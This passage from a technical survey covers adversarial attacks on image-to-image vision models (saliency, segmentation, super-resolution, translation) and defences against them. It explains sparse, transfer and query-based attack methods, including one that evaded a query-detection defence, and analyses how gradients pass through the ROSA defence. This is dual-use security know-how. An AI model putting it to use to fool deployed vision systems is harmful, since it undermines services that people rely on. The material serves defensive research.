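The attacker's choice of layer also affects the perturbation's pattern. Borji and colleagues found that feature-space attacks on saliency models worked better at deeper layers, and that layers with larger receptive fields gave sparser perturbations, which changed fewer pixels and were harder to see.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it, and it grows with each layer. In VGG-16, the basis of SalGAN's encoder, a unit in the second convolutional layer depends on a 5×5-pixel patch. The patch is 40×40 in the seventh layer and 196×196 in the thirteenth and last.

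This may explain the sparser patterns. To affect every unit in the second layer, an attacker has to change at least one pixel in every 5×5 patch, or about 4% of the image. In the last layer, a single pixel can affect units spread over a region nearly 200 pixels wide, so the attacker can concentrate on the few most influential pixels. In an ordinary network the receptive field grows with depth, so the findings about depth and receptive field may partly describe the same effect.

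The loss matters too. Different losses produced different perturbations for the same photo, and some of these partly cancelled when one was subtracted from another. For two perturbations of equal size $s$ with correlation $\rho$, the size of the difference is

$$\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| = s\sqrt{2(1 - \rho)}$$

If the two perturbations are unrelated, their difference is about 1.4 times as large as either one. If their correlation is 0.8, the difference is 0.63 times as large. Cancellation is therefore a sign that perturbations from the two losses exploit partly the same weakness, while what remains after subtraction is specific to each loss.

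Mądry and colleagues likewise found many different perturbations that degraded an image classifier's performance about equally. Shuffling a perturbation almost always makes it ineffective, but many other patterns would have worked besides the original.

### Searching fewer pixels

If only some pixels matter, an attacker can save effort by ignoring the rest. Che, Borji and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Adversarial Attack Against Deep Saliency Models Powered by Non-Redundant Priors* to attack saliency models whose parameters they couldn't access. They reason that neighbouring pixels in a photo carry much the same information, so an attack that computes gradients over the whole image does unnecessary computation and makes the perturbation more visible than it needs to be.

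Their method has two steps. The attacker takes a source model whose early layers are accessible and computes a loss on its hidden features, counting only the activations that correspond to salient regions. This gives a perturbation with many zeros. The attacker then moves to the target model and estimates its gradient from its outputs alone, by nudging the photo slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. For a nudge of length $h$ in direction $u$, the estimated slope is

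$$\frac{L(x + h\,u) - L(x)}{h}$$

The directions $u$ come from the perturbations computed on the source models. The paper calls these perturbations "non-redundant priors". Pixels where the prior is zero do not change.

The prior can greatly reduce the number of times an attacker must run the target model. Estimating a gradient one value at a time for a 256×256 colour image takes at least 196,608 runs. If the prior kept 5% of the values, the attacker would need fewer than 10,000, and changing many values together along the prior direction would reduce the number further. The approach works only if different saliency models are sensitive to roughly the same pixels. Che and colleagues report that their method had the best trade-off between attack strength and wasted perturbation among those they compared. They also ran 16 attacks on 18 deep saliency models, with and without access to the parameters,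 and presented the results as the first robustness benchmark for saliency.

### Smooth patterns and fine patterns

Choi and colleagues studied structure another way, by restricting an attack to either smooth or fine patterns. They used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). At each step of I-FGSM, they kept only one group of frequencies in the perturbation and removed the rest. In the main experiment, the low-frequency attack kept the lowest quarter of frequencies in each direction, and the high-frequency attack kept the highest quarter.

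The test compares two extremes and leaves out most waves, because each group contains only a sixteenth of them. The high-frequency group includes only waves that vary quickly both across and down the image, so fine vertical stripes, for example, belong to neither group.

The deblurring model, DeepDeblur, was more vulnerable to the low-frequency attack, while the super-resolution models were more vulnerable to the high-frequency attack.

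Choi and colleagues attribute this to what each model has to recover. Blur removes fine detail from a photo, so a deblurring network has to use the soft gradients that remain to infer where the sharp edges were. Those gradients are low-frequency, and a slight change to them can lead the network to draw the wrong edges.

A super-resolution network uses the finest detail in the small photo to fill in missing texture, so a faint, fine pattern can turn into strong false texture. Smooth areas pass through almost unchanged. If an attacker makes a patch of sky 5 levels brighter, that patch is also about 5 levels brighter in the enlarged photo.

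The low-frequency attack did damage the output of EDSR, one of the super-resolution models, but only by visibly changing the input. The vulnerability index scores damage lower when it requires a large input change, so it shows which pattern does the most damage for its size. The evidence is also uneven, covering five super-resolution networks but only one deblurring network.

The patterns that work best against super-resolution are also the ones that JPEG compression is most likely to remove.

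### The texture of universal perturbations

Universal perturbations show which patterns a model is sensitive to, because a pattern that works on every photo can't contain the outlines of any particular photo. Choi and colleagues magnified their perturbations and found a fine grain in those for image-to-image models and thicker, bolder shapes in those for image classifiers.

They suggest that pooling may be the reason. Classifiers often shrink their internal grids by pooling, which replaces each small block of numbers with a single number, such as their average. Many image-to-image models avoid pooling because the output would lack the lost detail. If a perturbation changes the four values in a 2×2 block by 8, −8, −8 and 8, the average change is 0 and the perturbation disappears. If it changes all four by 8, the average change is 8 and the perturbation remains. An attack on a network with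 pooling would then tend to produce larger blobs.

Choi and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis by adding or removing pooling, and one of their results fits it poorly. The denoising network DnCNN has no pooling, yet its universal perturbation consists of clumps of coloured pixels and looks more like a classifier's than any of the others did. They explain the clumps separately, arguing that the denoiser removes fine grain, so only coarser patterns get through.

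Both explanations fit the broader idea that an attack ends up with whatever texture the network fails to filter out. Saliency models would be a good test of the pooling explanation. SalGAN's encoder is a classifier that keeps its pooling layers, so universal perturbations against it should look bold even though its output is an image.

A perturbation's texture depends on the attack method as well as the network. The feature disruptive attack, which flattens the activity of a hidden layer, produced different patterns from I-FGSM on the same networks.

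### Clouds

An attacker can also hide a perturbation inside a change that people expect to see. In *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023) hid perturbations in clouds, which are common in satellite photos. Salient object detectors for these photos pick out objects such as ships, aircraft and buildings.

They begin with an artificial cloud, which they make by adding up random noise at several scales so that large soft shapes dominate. For a clean photo $I$ with brightness from 0 to 1, a cloud mask $M$ and an exposure map $E$, the cloudy photo is

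$$\hat{I} = I \odot E \odot (1 - M) + M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where $M$ is 0 there is no cloud, and where it is 1 the photo is pure white. The attacker starts with $E = 1$ everywhere and takes ten signed gradient steps that make the detector's mask worse. The steps can change $M$ by at most 0.03 and $E$ by at most 0.06. For a pixel of brightness 0.4 under a cloud of density 0.5, the ordinary cloud gives 0.70 and the attack can raise that to about 0.73. A second network, trained to tell ordinary clouds from adversarial ones, penalises changes that look artificial.

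The table shows the effect on a detector called DAFNet. The sizes are typical errors on the 0–255 scale, converted from the published PSNR values.

| Photo | Size of the change | F-beta |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 0.905 |
| Ordinary cloud | About 80 levels from the clean photo | 0.825 |
| Adversarial cloud | About 4 more levels from the cloudy photo | 0.257 |
| Ordinary cloud plus PGD | About 5 more levels from the cloudy photo | 0.138 |

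This is probably the clearest comparison of pattern and size for a pixel-to-pixel model. The ordinary cloud altered the photo about 20 times as much as the adversarial tuning did, but it lowered the detector's score by only 0.08, while the tuning lowered it by another 0.57. The two changes aren't independent, since the tuning acted on photos that the cloud had already made harder for the detector.

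PGD did more damage than the adversarial cloud but left visible flaws and moiré patterns. DAFNet scored 0.658 when only the exposure was tuned and 0.427 when only the cloud mask was tuned, so most of the damage came from the mask. On the same images, three other detectors scored 0.07 to 0.09 lower than they did under ordinary cloud.

The word "cloud" describes the attack's starting point better than the final perturbation, because the attack can change the mask separately at every pixel. Only the second network discourages it from adding fine noise to a smooth cloud. Nobody could arrange a real cloud this way. Sun and colleagues imagine an attacker who alters the image file after the satellite takes the photo, for instance during transmission.

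### A few pixels, changed completely

Sparse attacks limit how many pixels change but let each one change by any amount. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sparse attack on segmentation models that needs only the model's predicted labels. Each altered pixel takes one of eight extreme colours, with red, green and blue each set to 0 or 255.

Whether this perturbation counts as large depends on the norm. Under L-infinity, it is as large as possible. But setting 2.24% of the pixels in a mid-grey photo to extreme values changes the values by only about 3 levels on average, well below an attack that changes every value by 8.

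With so few pixels, placement is most of the problem. An older attack called RFPAR trains a small network, the agent, by trial and error to choose pixels anywhere in the photo. According to Song and colleagues, the agent tends to return to a few large or easily fooled regions and neglects the rest. SegPAR works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean photo and divide the photo into regions by predicted label, such as road, car and person.
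2. For each region, let the agent choose pixels inside it and a colour for each.
3. Run the model on the altered photo and reward the agent for every pixel whose label has newly changed from the original, with a penalty for every pixel that has gone back to its original label.
4. Keep the best set of changes, add to it in the next round, and stop after at most 1,000 runs of the model.

The penalty in step 3 replaces a cruder reward that counted every label change as progress, even a change back to the correct label. SegPGD addresses the same problem by keeping misclassified pixels in its loss.

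Song and colleagues tested 100 photos from each of three datasets. The table gives mIoU on street scenes, with the share of pixels changed in brackets.

| Network | Clean | RFPAR | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 79.8% | 17.6% (4.51%) | 10.1% (3.33%) |
| PSPNet | 79.3% | 15.3% (4.61%) | 5.7% (3.53%) |
| SegFormer | 80.2% | 56.6% (4.51%) | 34.1% (3.96%) |
| SETR | 78.0% | 52.7% (4.53%) | 48.1% (3.89%) |

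SegPAR did more damage than RFPAR with fewer pixels on all four networks. The last two networks resisted better. They are transformers, which can combine information from the whole image in every layer, and Song and colleagues attribute their resistance to this use of global context. On PASCAL VOC, changing 2.24% of the pixels cut DeepLabV3's score from 86.1% to 23.8%. A version hardened by adversarial training fell from 82.8% to 29.7% on that dataset, but only from 71.0% to 42.8% on street scenes.

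One side experiment isolates the effect of arrangement. Sparse-RS, an older attack that places pixels by random search, cut DeepLabV3's score on PASCAL VOC to 42.3%. With SegPAR's reward and no other changes, it cut the score to 25.8% while altering the same share of pixels, 4.84%. On street scenes, the new reward lowered the score much less, from 17.2% to 15.2%.

The main comparison included only optimised attacks. A baseline with the same number of extreme pixels placed at random would show how much of the damage comes from their placement and how much from the speckle itself.

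SegPAR sees only labels, but it often did more damage than PGD₀, a white-box sparse attack, and came close to sPGD, a stronger one. Both white-box attacks use the model's gradients, which should give them a clear advantage. Song and colleagues conclude that segmentation still lacks a strong white-box sparse attack, so the networks in the table may be more fragile than they appear.

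## Do attacks work on models the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker without the target's parameters can compute a perturbation on another model and hope it transfers, or send altered images to the target and learn from the outputs. In the first tests on fixation models, in 2019, perturbations hardly transferred. Perturbations computed on many models at once soon transferred much better, but these attacks allowed larger changes to the photo.

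### From one fixation model to another

Borji and colleagues computed perturbations on each of their fixation models and ran the perturbed photos through the others. The perturbations only slightly lowered the other models' correlation (CC) with human fixation maps. Transfer was weak even between the one-size and two-size versions of DVA, SalGAN and GazeGAN, which have similar base networks.

The attack itself may partly explain the weak transfer. It matches individual hidden maps of the source model to those of a guide image, and another network won't have learned the same maps in the same positions. It also didn't use momentum, which more than doubled the success of transferred perturbations in Dong and colleagues' tests on classifiers. Transfer between salient object detectors was mixed under a different attack, and one detector lost 30 points of F-beta to perturbations computed on another.

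### Four source models at a time

Che and colleagues, largely the same team, then designed an attack to transfer to new models. They started from Dong and colleagues' analogy between computing a perturbation and training a network. A perturbation computed on too few models fails on new ones, much as a network trained on too few examples fits their quirks and fails on new examples. Earlier ensemble attacks, which compute one perturbation against several source models, used fewer than eight because all the models had to fit in a graphics card's memory at once.

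The Serial-Mini-Batch-Ensemble-Attack (SMBEA), published in 2020, works through the source models in batches of four. Each batch starts from the perturbed photo and the gradient memory left by the previous batch. This memory should preserve the perturbation's pattern, which the researchers believed mattered more than its size.

SMBEA is a targeted attack with a guide image $G$. Within a batch it minimises

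$$L = L_{out}\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\sigma_n F_n(x^*),\; y_G\Big) + \lambda_1 \|x^* - x\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \omega_n D_n(x^*),\; \sum_{n=1}^{4} \omega_n D_n(G)\Big)$$

The first term compares the weighted average of the four models' outputs with $y_G$, the correct output for the guide. $L_{out}$ combines KL, average absolute error and CC for saliency models, and replaces KL with a loss on the features of a recognition network for translation models. The second term penalises large perturbations. The third compares hidden features $D_n$ of the attacked photo with those of the guide. The weights $\sigma_n$ and $\omega_n$ each sum to 1.

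Hidden features from different networks can't be averaged directly, because one layer may have 1,024 small maps and another 256 larger ones. The best of three solutions Che and colleagues tried divides each network's maps into the same number of groups, averages each group into one map and resizes these maps to a common size. A softmax then puts them all on one scale. Attacking deeper layers fooled the source models more, as it had in the earlier attack on single models.

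### The two update rules

Che and colleagues tried five optimisers and chose Adam, a standard method for training networks. With $g_t$ as the gradient of $L$ at step $t$, the rule for the first batch is

$$\hat g_t = \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.99\,v_{t-1} + 0.01\,\hat g_t^2$$

$$x_t = \mathrm{Clip}\left(x_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t/(1 - 0.9^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1 - 0.99^t)} + 10^{-8}}\right)$$

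Here $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ a running average of its square. Both start at zero, so the early averages are too small, and the divisions by $1 - 0.9^t$ and $1 - 0.99^t$ correct for this. The clip keeps each value between 0 and 1.

Dividing by the square root of $v$ evens out the step sizes across pixel values. If one value's gradient is always 10 and another's is always 1, plain gradient descent moves the first ten times as far, so the first uses up the budget while the second has barely changed. Under Adam, both move by $\alpha$ at every step. A value whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves under Adam because its average $m$ stays near zero, whereas a signed step would move it back and forth by the full step size.

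For every later batch, let $m'$ and $v'$ be the final averages of the batch before. The new batch starts from the previous photo, with $m_0 = 0.1\,m'$ and $v_0 = 0.01\,v'$, and adds the old averages again at each step:

$$x_t = \mathrm{Clip}\left(x_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t/(1 - 0.9^t) + 0.1\,m'}{\sqrt{v_t/(1 - 0.99^t) + 0.01\,v'} + 10^{-8}}\right)$$

The extra terms make the weight of the old average $m'$ decay more slowly. Each batch runs for at most 20 steps. The weight is 1 at step 1, about the same as that of the new gradient, and is still 0.11 at step 20. Without the extra terms, it would have dropped to 0.014 by then.

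The perturbation budget also grows from batch to batch. The reported budgets fit a rule in which each batch adds 0.6 times as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 2.5 times the first batch's budget.

### What SMBEA achieved

The table shows how much each target's score changed after five batches (20 source models). The rival is the strongest earlier ensemble attack under the same budget.

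| Target | Test images | Clean score | Random noise | Best rival | SMBEA | Mean L1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix | Street scenes (Cityscapes) | MSE 0.0139 | +0.0011 | +0.0230 | +0.0264 | 0.024 |
| pix2pixHD, first network only | Building fronts | MSE 0.0521 | +0.0013 | +0.0184 | +0.0275 | 0.028 |
| pix2pixHD, both networks | Maps and satellite photos | MSE 0.0255 | +0.0011 | +0.0116 | +0.0145 | 0.024 |
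| SALICON, online system | Photos with fixation maps | CC 0.7748 | −0.0003 | −0.2941 | −0.4180 | 0.078 |

The lead over the rival is clearest on SALICON, whose CC fell to 0.36, about the score Bylinskii and colleagues report for a plain blob at the centre of the image. When Borji and colleagues attacked a SALICON network directly, its CC fell to 0.28, so an attacker without the parameters came fairly close, although the two attacks had different limits on the perturbation.

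On street scenes, SMBEA raised pix2pix's typical error only slightly more than the rival attack did. The error was 30 brightness levels out of 255 on clean inputs, 49 under the rival attack and 51 under SMBEA. These figures measure distance from the correct picture, but SMBEA aims for the guide's output. Che and colleagues show how close it came to that output only in example pictures, as they do for their attack on the online version of DeepGaze II.

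The perturbation budgets allow mean changes of 0.024, about 6 levels out of 255, and 0.078, about 20 levels. Che and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as "quasi-imperceptible", but an average change of 20 levels would normally be easy to see, particularly in smooth areas such as sky. However, with the published step size $\alpha$ of 0.0002, a value can move by only about 0.02, or 5 levels, in 100 steps. Either the saliency perturbations stayed well under their budget or those experiments used larger steps.

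Larger budgets also make it hard to tell how much the extra source models helped. With one batch of source models and a budget of 0.034, SMBEA lowered SALICON's CC by 0.087. With three batches the drop was 0.302, but the budget had nearly doubled, and the drop from the rival attack also grew, from 0.078 to 0.253. In a separate test at equal budgets, removing either kind of gradient memory weakened transfer, so the memory seems to help.

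For saliency, Che and colleagues had 48 source models to draw on, made up of 16 originals and two variants of each. They made the variants by replacing the original's ordinary convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels, with convolutions that sample more widely spaced points or points that shift with the image. Each variant therefore shares most of its design with its original, so the set is less varied than 48 separate designs would be.

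SMBEA also transferred to two fixation models hardened by adversarial training. After seven batches, it had lowered the CC of GazeGAN by 0.326 and that of SAM-ResNet by 0.348. An ensemble attack with momentum lowered them by 0.206 and 0.226, and an ensemble attack using I-FGSM lowered them by less than 0.03. Che and colleagues excluded the two hardened models from the source models, but don't say whether they also excluded variants of the same designs.

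### From one task to another

SMBEA needs source models that perform the same task as the target. To test whether perturbations can transfer between tasks, Choi and colleagues added each model's universal perturbation to the other models' inputs.

Perturbations transferred best between models for the same task, but they also transferred across tasks to some extent. SRGAN, which enlarges photos, was especially vulnerable. Perturbations computed on translation models damaged it as much as those computed on other super-resolution models. The CycleGAN that turns photos into Van Gogh paintings was similarly vulnerable. Choi and colleagues again suggest GAN training as the reason.

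Transfer between image-to-image models and classifiers was usually weaker, but the perturbation computed on the denoising network DnCNN surprisingly changed the label that MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, gave to almost half the test images. DnCNN itself had resisted attack, but its clumped perturbation resembled those computed on classifiers, so texture may matter more for transfer here than how well the attack worked on the source model. Perturbations from classifiers did little to DnCNN. Testing MobileNetV2 on random clumps of the same size and strength could help show whether the clumps exploit a real shared weakness.

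*Cross-Task Attack* (Zeng, Gong and Jiang, 2024) is designed to work across tasks. It averages heat maps of the pixels that drove the decisions of a classifier, an object detector and a segmentation model, then inverts the average to mark the regions that none of the three models relied on. A network is then trained to produce perturbations that move a classifier's heat map into those regions. The method needs no labels, and the trained network perturbs a new photo in a single pass.

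With pixel changes limited to 16 out of 255, the method cut the mIoU of the segmentation model DeepLabV3 from 76.3% to 32.1%, while random noise left it at 71.2%. A combination of the strongest transfer attacks designed for classifiers cut it to 38.1%. With a limit of 10, the two attacks had nearly the same effect, leaving the mIoU at 58.7% and 59.2%. Zeng and colleagues did not test image translation or saliency prediction.

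### Hiding most of the picture

More recent work on transfer has concentrated on segmentation. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, argue that segmentation models resist transferred perturbations because they use context. If a perturbation damages the rider in a photo, the model can still recover the right label from the motorcycle underneath. Their attack takes that help away while it computes the perturbation:

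1. Divide the photo into 16 equal cells and choose a random patch in each.
2. Keep the patches and black out everything else.
3. Repeat until there are five differently masked copies.
4. Add up the gradients of the loss on all five copies and take one step.

With $M_j$ as the mask for copy $j$, the attack increases

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{5} L_{CE}\big(f((x + \delta) \odot M_j),\, y\big)$$

The target later receives the whole perturbed photo without a mask. Using new patches at every step also keeps the perturbation from depending on the regions the source model uses most.

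In one test, SegTrans used FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone (the recognition network that supplies a model's features) as the source model and attacked DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone. The target's mIoU on PASCAL VOC fell from 75.6% to 13.0%, compared with 25.7% under EBAD, an ensemble attack that was the strongest earlier method on average, and 37.7% under plain PGD. Over 12 such comparisons, SegTrans lowered mIoU by an average of 8.55 points more than EBAD and ran about twice as fast.

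Some of that advantage comes from larger perturbations. All the attacks had the same limit of 8 out of 255, but the published PSNR values imply a typical change of about 7.5 levels for SegTrans and 3.3 for EBAD. The momentum attack MI-FGSM typically changed values by about 6 levels and left the same target at 24.5%, so perturbation size doesn't explain the whole gain.

The choice of backbone made a large difference. Perturbations computed on FCN with ResNet-50 cut PSPNet with the same backbone from 71.5% to 1.7%, nearly the effect expected if the attacker had the target's parameters. Perturbations computed on FCN with the smaller MobileNet backbone left the same PSPNet at 28.4%. This seems to conflict with the first fixation results, where a similar base network didn't help. The fixation attack was weaker and aimed at a guide's features, so the difference may lie in the attacks. Song and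 colleagues tested only segmentation models, and running SegTrans on fixation models that share a backbone would test this directly.

### No segmentation model at all

Li and colleagues use a generative attack that gets its gradient from a diffusion model trained to generate photos from masks. The attack has no source model, so its perturbations can't overfit to one. Li and colleagues compared it with six transfer attacks on camouflaged object detection (finding objects that blend into their background), with perturbations limited to 8 out of 255.

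The generative attack lowered CC more than every rival did whenever the rival's source and target had different backbones. For example, a detector built on the transformer PVTv2 had a CC of 0.797 with the correct masks on clean photos. The generative attack cut this to 0.497, and the best rival, MI-FGSM computed on a detector with the transformer ViT, to 0.562. When the source and target shared a backbone, some rivals did far more damage.

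On segmentation with many classes, the generative attack was weaker than the best transfer attack. It lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 from 70.7% to 57.2%, while the best transfer attack lowered it to 36.7%. Each pixel has only one wrong label when there are two classes, but with 21 classes an ordinary attack can follow the loss towards whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. The diffusion model does not provide this guidance.

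Li and colleagues also tested salient object detection, using detectors that differ only in their backbone. In the last column, the attacker could run the target 100 times and keep the most damaging version of the perturbation.

| Backbone | CC, clean | CC, attacked | CC, attacked with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | 0.896 | 0.839 | 0.763 |
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.787 |
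| Swin (transformer) | 0.875 | 0.812 | 0.752 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.842 | 0.716 | 0.602 |
| VGG | 0.811 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

The damage is modest, especially to the transformers, and this experiment included no rival attacks for comparison.

The attack doesn't need a segmentation model, but it still needs a lot of labeled data. The diffusion model in this test was trained on 8,128 photos with masks, which an attacker could use to train an ordinary detector instead. The attack also needs the correct mask for each photo it perturbs. Its advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to guess the target's architecture.

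### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker who can run the target many times may not need another model. In a query-based attack, the attacker changes the photo slightly, checks whether the output got worse and keeps the changes that help. A pixel-to-pixel model gives the attacker detailed feedback, because each query returns a whole map from which the attacker can compute a precise loss.

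On camouflaged object detection, Li and colleagues compared several such attacks against a detector with ResNet-50. Its CC was 0.681 on clean photos.

| Attack | Queries per photo | CC after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Generative attack, choosing among its own steps | 100 | 0.323 |
| IASA, which learns where to place altered squares | 1,000 | 0.227 |
| Square Attack, which alters random squares | 10,000 | 0.162 |
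| SignHunter, which flips the signs of the changes | 10,000 | 0.088 |

SignHunter destroyed the output almost completely using 10,000 queries and no gradients. It took about 5 minutes per photo, or about 12 to 26 minutes on the transformer detectors. An online service's operator would probably notice 10,000 near-identical uploads, so recent work tries to succeed with far fewer.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker sees only the model's final answer, not its scores. Their attack, DPAttack, chooses a starting pattern before querying the model. It measures how strongly each frequency appears in small blocks of the photo, draws a random pattern with matching statistics and keeps only the signs, which determine whether each pixel value goes up or down. It then flips the signs in groups and keeps a flip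 if a smaller perturbation is now enough to change the answer.

Most of the tests are on classifiers. With pixel changes limited to about 13 out of 255, one version of the attack changed the label that Google's image-labelling service gave to every test photo, after 19 queries on average. The earlier attack ADBA succeeded on 53% of the photos. Against Segment Anything, with at most 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 36.0% of cases and ADBA on 4.5%. Half of DPAttack's successes took six queries or fewer, so the starting pattern must have been mainly responsible for them. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to each query, and Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries, then detected none of their attacks on a classifier.

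They did not test saliency or translation models. For saliency, the nearest equivalent is the 2021 attack that estimated gradients from the target's outputs but still needed source models to choose which pixels to change. For translation, the most recent evidence about closed systems comes from the tests on commercial image editors, where the attackers relied on transfer alone.

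## Can these models be defended?

Most defences against adversarial perturbations come from work on classifiers, and many of them are poorly suited to models that output images. The simplest ones process the image before the model runs, for instance by saving it as a JPEG, which removes much of a perturbation's fine detail. This usually doesn't change a classifier's answer. If the probability of "dog" falls from 97% on the original photo to 94% on the compressed copy, the answer is still "dog". But almost any change to the input of an image translation or restoration model changes its output, so a network that enlarges photos, for example, will also enlarge the compression damage.

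Surveys of defences tend to leave out pixel-to-pixel models. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers only image classification and object detection.

### Cleaning the input

Choi and colleagues tried five defences on their image-to-image models. Three alter the input: JPEG compression, random resizing, and bit reduction, which rounds pixel values to a coarser scale. The fourth, geometric self-ensembling, runs the model on flipped and rotated copies of the input, reverses those changes in the outputs, and averages the results. The fifth is adversarial training on perturbations generated with I-FGSM.

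Overall the defences lowered the vulnerability index, and JPEG lowered it most. Even with JPEG, the index stayed above 1, so the outputs still degraded more than the inputs. JPEG also reduced output quality most when there was no attack, measured by PSNR against the correct picture. Self-ensembling preserved clean quality best, as might be expected of a technique that super-resolution researchers introduced to improve their results, and adversarial training came second. In sample pictures from the super-resolution model EDSR, the attack's damage remained plainly visible under every defence. The paper describes no attack that takes the defence into account, so the defences are probably weaker than these results suggest.

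Input processing should harm a salient object detector less, since each pixel's score only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Results from Li and colleagues are consistent with this. They attacked the detector DSS on HKU-IS photos, limiting perturbations to 25 out of 255, and compared their own defence, ROSA, with four defences developed for classifiers.

| Defence for DSS | F-beta, clean | F-beta, attacked |
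|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| JPEG compression | 87.3% | 12.6% |
| Bit reduction | 87.1% | 31.8% |
| Smoothing filter | 85.9% | 54.9% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ROSA | 88.5% | 83.2% |

JPEG compression lowered performance on clean photos by only 0.2 points, but it stopped very little of the attack. Total-variation smoothing, which reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, worked best of the borrowed methods.

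### Shuffling the pixels

ROSA relies on the fact that rearranging a perturbation's values usually stops it from working. It adds one step before the detector and another after it.

The first step divides the photo into small regions of similar colour, called superpixels, and randomly shuffles the pixels within each one. This breaks up the perturbation's fine pattern but leaves object outlines mostly intact, because superpixel borders tend to follow them. Li and colleagues preferred shuffling to averaging each region because they thought it would also make the detector rely on contrast between regions instead of familiar object types.

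The second step repairs the rough map that the detector produces from the shuffled photo. It treats every pixel as linked to every other and looks for the map $s$ that minimises

$$\sum_i U(s_i, r_i) + \sum_{i<j} V(s_i, s_j)$$

The first sum penalises departures from the rough map $r$. The second penalises giving different labels to two pixels that are alike, with a strength proportional to

$$\omega_1 \exp\left(-\frac{|p_i - p_j|^2}{2 \cdot 160^2} - \frac{|c_i - c_j|^2}{2 \cdot 3^2}\right) + \omega_2 \exp\left(-\frac{|p_i - p_j|^2}{2 \cdot 3^2}\right)$$

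where $p$ is a pixel's position, $c$ its colour, and the weights $\omega$ come from training. For two pixels 10 apart with the same colour, the first exponential is 0.998. If their colours differ by 6 levels it falls to 0.14, so a perturbation of 25 levels could easily cut the links inside an object. ROSA therefore takes the colours from a copy of the photo that it has smoothed with an edge-preserving filter.

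Li and colleagues retrained the detector and the repair step together on clean photos, with no adversarial examples. They also tested the parts separately, on versions of DSS trained with fewer photos. Under attack, the undefended version scored 51.1%. The repair step alone raised the score to 53.9%, shuffling alone to 79.1%, and the two together to 82.2%. Shuffling alone lowered the score on clean photos by about 4 points, and adding the repair step restored most of that loss.

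### The gradient goes through the shuffle

Li and colleagues argue that ROSA is hard to attack directly because the shuffling step has no learnable parameters, so an attacker can't send gradients back through it to the image. But the attacker needs the derivative with respect to the pixels, and learnable parameters have nothing to do with that. If shuffling moves pixel 3 to position 7, the gradient at position 7 belongs to pixel 3. With the shuffle written as a matrix $P$,

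$$\nabla_x L(f(Px)) = P^\top \nabla_z L(f(z)), \qquad z = Px$$

The superpixel borders also depend on the photo and change abruptly, but an attacker can treat them as fixed for a small perturbation. Gradients already pass through the repair step, since the detector is trained through it.

The remaining obstacle is that the attacker doesn't know which shuffle ROSA will draw. The usual solution is to average the gradient over many shuffles. Pixels in one superpixel have similar colours and are equally likely to land anywhere inside it, so their average gradients should be nearly equal, and the attack would tend to shift each region's colour as a whole. Shuffling can't undo such a shift because it is the same for every pixel in the region. However, with 300 superpixels and three colour channels, the attacker would set only 900 numbers instead of hundreds of thousands. The attack might fail for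 that reason, and an experiment would be needed to find out.

ROSA's own tests can't settle whether these models can be defended. In the harder test, Li and colleagues computed perturbations on the DSS network inside ROSA, without the shuffling or repair steps. ROSA scored 83.2% on these perturbations and 83.5% on perturbations from a separate DSS network. The scores are close because neither attack was designed to survive shuffling.

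Classifier researchers have met this problem repeatedly. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, a training method called defensive distillation cut attackers' success on one network from 95% to under 0.5% by shrinking the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient carries a factor of $1/(1 + e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so that much shrinkage corresponds to a margin of about 69. A tiny gradient alone wouldn't stop FGSM or PGD, which use only its sign. But in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and gives these attacks no sign to use.

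The images that fooled the network still existed, but the attacks could no longer find them. Che and colleagues note that a later attack by Carlini and Wagner broke the defence. That attack uses the raw scores, whose gradients don't vanish when the probability rounds to 1.

Attackers can also get around a hidden gradient without changing the loss. If a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG, an attacker can compute gradients as if that step left the image unchanged. Perturbations made for an undefended model may also work on the defended one, and some attacks need no gradients. A defence that only hides gradients has to withstand all of these attacks, and many have failed against at least one.

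### Learned noise

Some evidence already suggests that ROSA's figures depended on a weak attack. Wang and colleagues introduced a rival defence, LeNo (learnable noise), and fitted both defences to GateNet, a newer detector. They tested them on HKU-IS with a limit of 20, along with L2P, an earlier learned-noise defence for classifiers.

| GateNet with | Clean | ROSA's attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
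| No defence | 94.3% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 31.3% |
| ROSA | 92.8% | 92.1% | 83.1% | 55.4% |
| L2P | 82.4% | 81.7% | 77.6% | 65.2% |
| LeNo | 92.8% | 92.6% | 83.8% | 65.4% |

ROSA kept almost all of GateNet's accuracy against the attack from its own paper and lost 37 points to ten steps of PGD.

LeNo adds noise to the network's features instead of to the image. After the first layers, it adds two strips of Gaussian noise, one running down the middle of the feature grid and one across it, each scaled by learned weights. The noise is strongest where the strips overlap and absent in the corners, a design that assumes salient objects are usually near the centre. One channel of the decoder's last stage learns to estimate the average of the noisy features, which should help the network separate the noise from the image.

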